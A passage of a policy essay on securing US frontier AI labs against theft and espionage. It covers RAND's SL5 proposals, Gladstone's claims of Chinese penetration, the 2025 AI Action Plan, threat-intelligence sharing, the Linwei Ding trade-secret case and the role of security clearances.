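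Some evidence suggests that labs do hold back on security. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitment for comparable models. Gladstone quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders did not care about security because nobody would dismiss them for neglecting it, but they would lose their chance at glory if they fell behind.

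### What SL5 would require

Nevo divides the work into five parts:

- Hardware: chips and servers that resist tampering and leak no useful signals, with a record of where each component came from. The government might also approve trusted suppliers and stockpile critical parts.
- Software: audits of the code that labs depend on, and replacement of its insecure pieces. For the most important code he wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.
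- People: screening, plus access controls that prevent any one employee from copying or altering the weights alone. Key staff might need personal protection.
- Facilities: a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run finished models without training new ones, then full-scale data centres.
- Operations: the quarterly test attacks, and intelligence staff who work specifically on threats to AI systems.

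Securing the software alone is a huge job. A leading lab may depend on billions of lines of code, and IFP notes that it took five years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. IFP hopes AI will make such verification much faster.

Nevo expects the full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants agencies to coordinate the programme over two to three years. The government would own the sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Hammond wanted similar government-owned data centres in 2023, whereas Fist leaves construction to private companies with federal help. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, thought the Trump administration would never accept a new Manhattan Project. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he proposed copying the partnership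 that produced the Covid-19 vaccines, with the government coordinating the labs and protecting them from foreign spies.

Other time estimates are less encouraging than Nevo's. An AI security expert told Gladstone that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings, which can take well over a year to construct. IFP wanted the Defense Department to begin with a pilot cluster at SL4, because in early 2025 no AI training data centre had reached even that level.

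By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic about one type of data centre. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that engineers could build with proven technology to run trained models. It would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The facility would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so a company that sells a constantly updated chatbot to the public could not run its main business there. RAND therefore recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilots.

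### What Gladstone found, and its claim about the labs

Gladstone spent a year on its April 2025 report and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Former special forces operators identified a sabotage attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months, and possibly a year. Gladstone removed the details from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the method. Gladstone says that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

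The report also covers the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps working when the server is off. Anyone who takes over this chip gains privileged access to the server. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply, and Gladstone expects Chinese intelligence to target it. Hardware can also leak information. Someone showed the researchers how to work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone, though copying a large model's weights would be much harder.

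Gladstone goes much further when it says that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. It has four main kinds of evidence:

- The judgment of people it does not name. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience thought all the labs were severely penetrated. Lab insiders said that states were regularly stealing model weights.
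- Specific cases without public details. A former senior intelligence official said China had obtained unpublished Google research. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for *TIME*, adds that the researchers heard of one attack on a large company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property.
- Public cases, including Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google, a Chinese group's phishing of OpenAI staff and the theft of a Microsoft key that gave Chinese hackers access to sensitive data.
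- Opportunity. Many researchers at the labs are Chinese nationals, and Beijing puts pressure on people through their relatives. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable weights, and said they went unfixed for months.

The public cases show that China is interested and sometimes succeeds, but only the Google case is a theft of AI secrets from a frontier developer. The phishing was an attempt, and Microsoft is not the same as a lab. The former researcher did not say that anyone had used the flaws, and OpenAI told *TIME* that the claims "appear outdated". The number of Chinese employees at a lab does not show that any of them is a spy. The anonymous officials may well know more than they can say, but outsiders cannot tell whether the officials have evidence about every lab or are generalising from one or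 two.

Gladstone says that Americans "should assume" China has all the labs' algorithmic secrets, because stealing them would be easy, and adds that it has no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. That assumption is sensible for someone designing defences, but Gladstone conflates it with a finding that the thefts took place. The evidence makes it likely that China has obtained secrets from at least one frontier developer, but does not support "almost certainly" for all of them.

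The case for hardening data centres does not depend on the claim. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *TIME* that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

### Cost, delay and Chinese parts

Tens of billions of dollars is a lot of public money to spend on countering a threat that might not grow as predicted. Gladstone replies that new power plants and data centres would still be useful if superintelligence never arrived, as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom were. That is true of the electricity supply but less so of the security features, which are expensive because ordinary customers do not need them. A better reply is that the sum is small compared with the industry's own spending. JPMorgan expected AI infrastructure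 to need up to $4.1 trillion of financing by 2030, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026). A $50 billion programme would be a little over 1 per cent of that.

Security also slows research. Gladstone concedes that falling behind China because of burdensome rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of leaks, and wants government support for tools that make secure work less tedious. Nevo proposes "optionality", which means developing the defences now and using them only if models become important enough to need them. That postpones the burden on researchers, but it works only if suitable buildings are ready in time. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told *TIME* that the country could end up with dozens of data centres that nobody can upgrade to the necessary standard. Keeping the option open for facilities therefore means paying for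 at least some secure construction early.

Chinese parts are the hardest problem to solve. Gladstone says that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could give saboteurs a way in. A former intelligence official told the firm that only control of every step, from mining the minerals to installing the equipment, would guarantee safety. Moving that production to the United States or its allies would take years. This conflicts with the other half of Fist's bargain, since a company in a hurry will buy whatever transformer it can get. Gladstone suggests government purchase guarantees for an American alternative to ASPEED's chips. In August 2026 Washington announced tighter limits on some foreign power equipment, partly because AI data centres use so much of it. Such limits make sites safer but may slow construction.

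### Can a lab say no?

Fist's security commitments are formally voluntary, though an opponent of regulation could object that they amount to a mandate. A company can decline the aid, build elsewhere and set its own level of security. Recipients of public grants and loans routinely accept conditions.

A loan to one lab takes nothing directly from another, but a priority order moves one buyer to the front of the queue for turbines, so everyone else waits longer. If manufacturers have sold out for years ahead and the zones take most of what remains, a lab that refuses the conditions may be unable to get power in time to compete. The offer stays voluntary in practice only while labs can get electricity another way without a ruinous delay, as xAI did in Memphis.

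Fist's allies do not rule out mandatory security measures. Nevo writes that the government could later require companies to use the new defences, reward them for doing so or let them decide. Gladstone expects that executive orders or laws will have to set stricter requirements for the large cloud companies that host frontier models.

The government could also struggle to enforce the bargain. A lab gets its permit and turbines at the start but has to pay for security every year. Once the power plant is running, officials still need leverage over the company, such as loan terms that let them demand early repayment.

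### What existed by late 2026

By August 2026, the security side of the bargain had produced mostly documents and meetings. In July NIST, the federal standards agency, published a first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compared threats with existing defences and made basic recommendations. The draft carries out a request in Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on RAND's SL3 standard, a proposed SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI. The SL5 group that Lisa Thiergart co-leads had more than 50 participants from labs, government and suppliers and was writing a technical roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In August RAND was still urging others to start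 detailed design and prototypes of its SL5 facility.

Some research had begun at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which set up a data centre institute with cybersecurity as one of its six subjects, according to ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*. The other five were mainly about cooling, power and the grid.

The closest thing to a hardened AI facility was a planned AI cloud for American intelligence and defence agencies. The cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos intended to run it in data centres accredited for classified information, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. The project might teach engineers how to run AI chips in such buildings, but it would not protect the model weights that labs keep elsewhere.

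In September 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a data-centre company that works with Google and Anthropic, 凤凰网 reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It would be the largest loan the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has ever made. The money would strengthen American production of data-centre components, which could eventually reduce dependence on Chinese parts, but it would not pay for a secure data centre.

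## The AI Action Plan and the sharing of threat intelligence (July 2025)

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 tasks for federal agencies. The Trump administration used the plan to offer AI companies help against hackers and spies, without requiring them to take security measures in return.

Trump had ordered the plan that January. In a February notice in the Federal Register (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited suggestions and said one aim was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI work. Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, was the primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. A staff drafter writes for his superiors and has to satisfy many agencies, so the plan is weak evidence of Ball's own views.

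### What the labs and Hammond asked for

Anthropic made the fullest request for protection. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) argued that a stolen frontier model would give an adversary the product of chips that American export controls had denied it. One successful theft could therefore do serious harm to the whole system of controls. The company asked the government to:

- open classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could warn each other about attackers;
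- speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
- have NIST write security standards for the computer clusters that train and run AI models;
- write security requirements into federal contracts, so that companies had a reason to meet them.

The contract terms would bind only labs that wanted to sell to the government. But Anthropic also asked for a study of the stricter security requirements that highly autonomous models might need. It added that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers like Anthropic to test for them.

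Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for classified threat intelligence, citing Chinese economic espionage as one reason. In return for working with a single federal "front door" on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", labs would get liability protection and exemption from state laws on frontier model security. His example of such a law was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access, but which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI was therefore asking for both federal help in protecting its models and exemption from state rules that might require it to protect them. Lehane did suggest rules on model weights and personnel for data centres abroad that use American technology.

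The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, asked for less than either. It wanted voluntary government testing and better sharing of information about national security risks such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It did not ask for help against theft, so Anthropic's list was not the industry's common position.

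Samuel Hammond's submission for the Foundation for American Innovation, *Developing an AI Action Plan*, did not ask for help against model theft either. It discussed China at length but focused on chip smuggling, and called for more export-control inspectors, rewards for people who report smugglers, and a way to check where exported chips end up.

Hammond proposed an AI Operations Center that would work with the FBI, the Pentagon and other agencies to monitor frontier developments around the clock. It would get up-to-date information from companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel businesses to answer its questions. He also wanted to bring back part of a Biden order that required developers of potentially dangerous models to report to the government. The order had applied above a set amount of computing power, but Hammond's version would cover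 models that significantly advanced the state of the art.

He also adopted Tim Fist's idea of Special Compute Zones, but left out the security commitments that Fist wanted in exchange. In early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government for more information, while FAI's main writer on AI wanted the labs to disclose more to it.

### What the plan offers

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the full text, includes a short section headed "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". In it, the White House calls it "essential" for the government to address security risks to American AI companies, their talent and their intellectual property. Its single recommendation is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and the intelligence agencies should "collaborate with leading American AI developers to enable the private sector to actively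 protect" its innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. Under this recommendation, the companies would protect their own innovations with the government's help.

The plan's best-known security proposal appears in a different section, on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. There the White House tells DHS to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a body through which organisations in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks. The AI-ISAC is meant to promote the sharing of information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The surrounding text is mostly about organisations that use AI, and warns that attackers may corrupt a system's training data or trick it with misleading inputs. Labs could fit in as part of the information technology sector,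 but the plan does not mention them as members.

Two related recommendations would have the government share information with companies. DHS should "issue and maintain guidance" on weaknesses specific to AI, and agencies should share known weaknesses with the private sector "as appropriate", which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

The plan sets a much higher standard for high-security data centres, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. The White House tells agencies to "create new technical standards" for these sites and to advance the use of classified computing. But the section's heading specifies that the data centres are for "Military and Intelligence Community Usage". A lab could apply the standards to its own buildings, but the plan does not require or fund this.

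| Request in early 2025 | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Channels for warnings, including classified ones | Anthropic; Lehane for OpenAI | A promise to collaborate, and an AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure |
| Faster security clearances | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Security standards for AI clusters | Anthropic | Standards for military and intelligence data centres |
| Security terms in federal contracts | Anthropic | Nothing on protecting a lab's models |
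| Exemption from state laws on frontier models | Lehane for OpenAI | Pressure on states through federal AI funding, but no exemption |
| Compulsory disclosure by labs | Hammond, for the Foundation for American Innovation | Nothing |

The administration was willing to impose requirements in other areas. The plan tells agencies to "require" federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would also limit government contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Anthropic had suggested using the same kind of leverage to improve security. The closest the plan comes to a security rule for AI companies is an instruction to "ensure" that the infrastructure behind AI contains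 no technology from foreign adversaries. If agencies turned that into a regulation, it would restrict what data-centre builders could buy.

The plan does not bind anyone by itself. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes its contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission and welcomed the attention to "security coordination", but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. On lab security, the plan gave Anthropic a general commitment to work together but few of the specific measures it had asked for.

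### Hammond wants reporting to be compulsory

The day after the plan's publication, Hammond called it a "breath of fresh air" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) and praised it for avoiding "sweeping, reactive regulation". He preferred investment in information sharing, oversight and research. He also thought extremely powerful autonomous AI systems could plausibly emerge within 18 months.

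He then went further than the plan, writing that basic monitoring of the top labs had long been his main recommendation. He said the labs had so far been good about voluntarily reporting incidents and sharing information, but that their ability to omit or delay relevant information "shouldn't even be an option". He did not explain in the post how to remove that option, but his submission offers a way to do it through the compulsory powers of the Defense Production Act.

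His praise of the labs' record was generous, since OpenAI, for example, had not told the FBI about its 2023 break-in. That case supports his conclusion better than his premise, because OpenAI made the kind of choice that he wanted to take away from the labs.

Hammond also wrote that the AI-ISAC would enable "prompt incident reporting and communications" between leading AI companies and the government. This went beyond the plan, whose entry on the centre mentions neither incident reporting nor AI labs. ISACs also generally depend on voluntary participation. DHS could still build the centre Hammond described, but it would first have to bring in the labs and then obtain legal authority to compel reports from them.

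Someone can favour compulsory reporting and still oppose most regulation of AI. A lab that has to report break-ins can still decide how to train its models and how much to spend on security, so reporting would cost far less than meeting RAND's higher security levels. But an operations centre that collected current information on every leading lab would be an excellent target for spies, a risk Hammond did not discuss in either document. Hackers have stolen sensitive government files before.

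### How a warning reaches a company

Compulsory reporting would send information from labs to officials, but threat intelligence mostly has to go from officials to labs first. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as who they are, what they want and how they break in. The most useful items are often small technical traces called indicators, such as the internet address of a server the attackers use. A warning goes through four steps.

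1. **Collection.** An agency learns of an attack by intercepting communications, from an informant or from an earlier victim.
2. **Release.** The original report is usually classified, because a reader could work out how the agency obtained it. Officials can remove the revealing parts and declassify the rest. Or they can show more of it to an employee with a security clearance, in a place approved for secret material.
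3. **Action.** The company's security staff search their records for the indicators, shut the attackers out and repair the weakness.
4. **Report back.** The company tells the agency what it found. The agency can then look for the same attackers elsewhere and warn their other targets.

An ISAC helps mainly with the second and fourth steps. It can send a released warning to all its members at once, and it can tell the other members what happened to a victim without naming it.

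Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between Chinese hackers. The hackers have broken into an American lab through a flaw in the software its contractors use to log in, and have started copying a model's weights to a rented server. Sharing the full messages would reveal which Chinese network the NSA can read, so analysts cut them down to the software's name and the server's address. An FBI agent then phones the lab to pass on both.

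The lab's one employee with a clearance reads a fuller version and learns that the hackers are after the weights. She can tell her colleagues to check the storage servers first, but can't tell them why. They find a contractor's account sending data to the suspicious address, disable the account, and notice a second address in the logs, which the lab reports to the FBI. An ISAC sends both addresses to other labs, and one of those labs finds the same hackers in its own network.

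The warning's usefulness depends on how quickly the government releases it. With the 10-megabit cap from the earlier example, copying a trillion-weight model takes about 18.5 days. If the NSA intercepts the messages on the first day and the warning arrives two days later, the hackers have 11 per cent of the file. After ten days they have 54 per cent, which would probably still not give them a working model. After three weeks they have all of it. Without the cap, they would finish within hours, and the warning would almost certainly come too late. A warning system therefore helps most at labs that have already slowed thieves down.

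### Secrecy, lawsuits and an expiring law

Secrecy causes the delay in the second step. Officials have reason to be cautious, because they can permanently lose a source by releasing too much, a worse outcome than leaving a company less well protected. Their warnings may therefore be too vague for a company's security team to act on. Having more lab staff with security clearances would help, which is why Anthropic asked for clearances and communication channels together. The compulsory reporting Hammond wants would not fix this problem, because the delay is on the government's side.

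Fear of lawsuits is more likely to block the fourth step. A lab that reports a break-in creates a record that customers or shareholders could use against it, and its logs may contain private information about users. It may also worry that what it tells the FBI will reach a regulator. To address these concerns, Lehane asked for strong protections on any information companies share.

Antitrust law is another worry, because it restricts agreements between rivals such as the labs. The legal risk is small if they exchange only technical details about attackers. American antitrust officials advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to be a problem. The risk would be much greater if labs used the same meetings to agree on prices, release dates or which customers to refuse.

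Congress dealt with much of this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies share indicators voluntarily, and the act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. It also exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law, exempts the shared information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it.

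But Congress had limited the law to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan recommended more sharing. Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. These short renewals make it harder for a lab's lawyers to decide in advance whether staff may call the FBI in an emergency.

The act also fits some kinds of espionage better than others, because it deals with technical evidence of attacks on computer systems, such as the server address in the invented case. RAND's specialists worried most about leaks like a researcher passing on secrets in conversation. A lab that suspected this would instead have evidence about the researcher's travel, friendships and money, and the 2015 act would probably give it little protection for sharing that.

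### From playbook to law

The most definite federal step on lab security came from Congress and began before the Action Plan appeared. In June 2025, four House members introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. According to MeriTalk, they included John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat.

Their bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending against theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers. The agency would have identified weak points in advanced data centres and at AI developers, and worked out which stolen items would help a rival most. The bill's definition of theft covers weights, "core algorithmic insights" and the misuse of public interfaces, which could include some distillation.

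The House sponsors also wanted the NSA to say which levels of security, "if any", needed substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. They wanted it to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with staff vetting, security clearances and counterintelligence. Hammond and Leopold Aschenbrenner had both argued for something like this. The sponsors asked only for a study, and added that nothing in the provision on levels of security authorised "any regulatory or enforcement action".

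In November, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced their own version, FedScoop reported. The text in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) leaves out the hypothetical government project and is closer to a manual. It would require the NSA to address both theft and sabotage, and to cover the supply chain as well as the labs. The NSA's guidance would include how to protect weights, vet employees and counter spies. The agency would also prepare classified material for briefing "service providers", which could help with the second step of the warning chain.

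A month later the idea became law as Section 6601 of the annual defence act, in force since 18 December 2025. The section shares its title, "Artificial intelligence security guidance", with the Senate bill's main provision. According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial intelligence security guidance")* (2025), it requires the NSA's director to develop guidance against theft or sabotage by nation states, work with outside experts, and publish and update the results in classified or unclassified form. If the Senate bill's timetable applies, a final report to Congress would be due on 18 December 2026.

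Using the defence act as the legislative vehicle probably mattered. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the act as "must-pass" legislation of more than 3,000 pages, so a modest instruction to one agency can pass without a separate political fight. Standalone AI bills have rarely passed. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted in early August 2026, a law against intimate deepfakes.

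The AI-ISAC has no comparable law behind it. The White House gave DHS no deadline, budget or membership rules for the centre, and did not say whether the labs would belong to it. In September 2026 the agencies issued their joint warning about distillation in their own names, which existing powers allowed. Work on the high-security data centres is further along, since NIST has at least published its draft analysis.

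Section 6601 imposes a duty on the NSA but none on the labs, which are free to ignore the guidance. The guidance will help a company that wants better security but does not know what Chinese intelligence can do. It will help much less if a company already knows its weaknesses but has put off fixing them for fear of falling behind its rivals.

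## Insiders, security clearances and the evidence of theft (2026)

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

### How Ding took the files

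Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helped the chips in its data centres run efficiently, and his job gave him access to much of what he later copied. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said that using Notes helped him avoid immediate detection.

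The jury heard that a former Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

Around June 2022, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company.

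Google caught him at the end of that year:

- **2 December 2023.** Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- **8 December.** He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads.
- **14 December.** He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- **26 December.** He resigned. Less than two weeks earlier, and so apparently after signing the statement, he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.
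- **29 December.** Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads.
- **6 January 2024.** The FBI carried out its first search, the day before his flight.

Google also found security camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024).

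### Theft without espionage

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew his theft would benefit a foreign government.

The prosecutors' evidence included Ding's late 2023 application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also said he meant to help two state-controlled entities. But the thefts the jury considered had ended in April 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese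 economic espionage charges*. In his August ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nobody had shown that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

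The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, three companies linked to it, and Zhisuan (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed 7 per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

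### What the case proves

Google logged file transfers, restricted sensitive material to staff who needed it, compared where employees logged in with where they badged in, and limited network access from China. Ding, an engineer with legitimate access, still copied and uploaded documents for almost a year. Google found those uploads nearly eight months after the last one, and only because he uploaded a second batch and promoted his company in public. A lab with weaker controls would have had less chance of catching him.

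The case does not show that anyone has stolen a model's weights, because none of the seven categories of secrets consisted of weights. The documents would help someone build and run the machines that train models, but copying Google's chips would still require a factory able to make them.

The Ding case gives only modest support to the argument that labs need the state. Google's own staff discovered the theft, and the FBI then did ordinary police work by securing the evidence before Ding could fly out. Google's main gap was not knowing that he was running a company in China. An intelligence agency that watched Chinese incubators and talent programmes might have learned this months earlier and warned Google. Several former officials asked Congress for that kind of help in 2026.

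### Feith's counterintelligence map

The House Intelligence Committee heard from four former officials and security specialists on 21 July. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies were now among the targets, so the concern extends beyond the right.

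By then, the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it. It had, however, given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks in protecting quantum research.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute and a former Trump administration official, later gave the committee a fuller plan. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* argues that American counterintelligence is looking in the wrong places. During the Cold War, the most sensitive technology was mostly in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors. Much of it now belongs to AI labs, chip makers, cloud companies and start-ups, whose staff travel, publish and change jobs.

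Feith is especially worried about start-ups. A small company can become strategically important within months, for example when a prototype works. He calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and says Washington has no system for noticing it, so officials too often find out only because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

He makes five recommendations:

1. The intelligence agencies should lead a formal effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify companies that have crossed the threshold and learn how China is targeting them.
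2. Government and the frontier labs should agree on a lasting "security compact". The government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and fast coordination during incidents. Labs would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response.
3. Agencies should protect the land around sensitive sites and treat large data centres as critical parts of the power grid.
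4. Export controls should stop China from buying, renting, smuggling or stealing advanced computing power, or the machines to make it.
5. The United States and its allies should make more of the hardware they now buy from China.

The threshold idea fits start-ups better than frontier labs, because officials already know about labs like OpenAI. For the labs, the useful part of Feith's plan is the compact, but he is less clear about what happens if a lab refuses it. For companies in general, he wants help to be voluntary at first, with stronger obligations only for those that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. Yet he also wants counterintelligence "built into any emerging federal framework for frontier AI", which could make the standards compulsory.

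Feith presents Ding's conviction for economic espionage as a warning. A court overturned that conviction, but Feith's point about insiders does not depend on it, because Google lost the documents whether or not Ding was working for Beijing. The ruling does make the case weaker evidence of how the Chinese state operates.

Feith also acknowledges that many Americans distrust government competence and large national programmes. He answers that if the state lacks a capacity that national security requires, it should build one. This argument is harder for someone who generally wants a smaller state than for someone who mainly wants a stronger one.

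### How a security clearance works

Some of this help depends on security clearances, which are also a way to vet staff. The process has four stages:

1. **Sponsorship.** Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency, or a company that already does classified work for one, must put the person forward and show that the job requires access to classified information.
2. **Investigation.** The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and crimes. Investigators check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them.
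3. **Adjudication.** An official weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money problems and outside work. Having relatives abroad does not automatically rule someone out. The official asks whether a foreign government could use those relatives to apply pressure.
4. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs while the person holds the clearance. The holder must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

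A security clearance does not entitle its holder to see every secret at that level. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see a particular document.

The company needs a separate facility clearance, which also requires a sponsor and a need for classified access. The government examines whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company, clears its key managers, and requires it to run an insider-threat programme. Storing classified documents on site requires further approval. A lab with large foreign investors might therefore have to change how it is governed before taking part, even if all its engineers were American.

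### A few cleared employees or all of them

A lab could receive warnings if only its head of security, some analysts and a few executives held clearances, while its researchers carried on as before. Anthropic's 2025 request for faster clearances makes sense on this scale. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from early 2025, similarly recommends classified briefings, modelled on a programme for companies that run critical infrastructure. Its reason is that Chinese hackers inside a lab could end up knowing more about the lab's unreleased models than American national security leaders do, a concern that has little to do with vetting.

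Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted clearances for research staff generally. RAND's Sella Nevo would apply the strictest rules only to the small groups that work directly with a model's weights. Feith asked for "vetting support" without specifying how many employees the government should vet or whether they would need clearances.

Security clearances are a poor legal fit for vetting every researcher at an AI lab, because they control access to the government's classified information, and a lab's weights and training methods are ordinarily private property. To require clearances for everyone, the government would have to classify the work, write the condition into contracts or pass a new law.

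People can be vetted without a security clearance. Operators of American nuclear power plants must investigate the background of anyone who works unescorted in protected areas, including an FBI criminal record check, but this does not make the workers eligible to read classified documents. Congress could create a similar check for people who handle model weights, so that labs could use federal records without turning their research into a secret government programme.

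A rule requiring security clearances would have kept Ding out, because normally only citizens can hold them. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021 but was not a citizen. The same rule would have excluded every other foreign engineer. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 could not have revealed a job offer that he received in 2022. Continuous vetting would have had a better chance, because he spent nearly five months in China while employed at Google, but somebody would still have had to ask what he was doing there.

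### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

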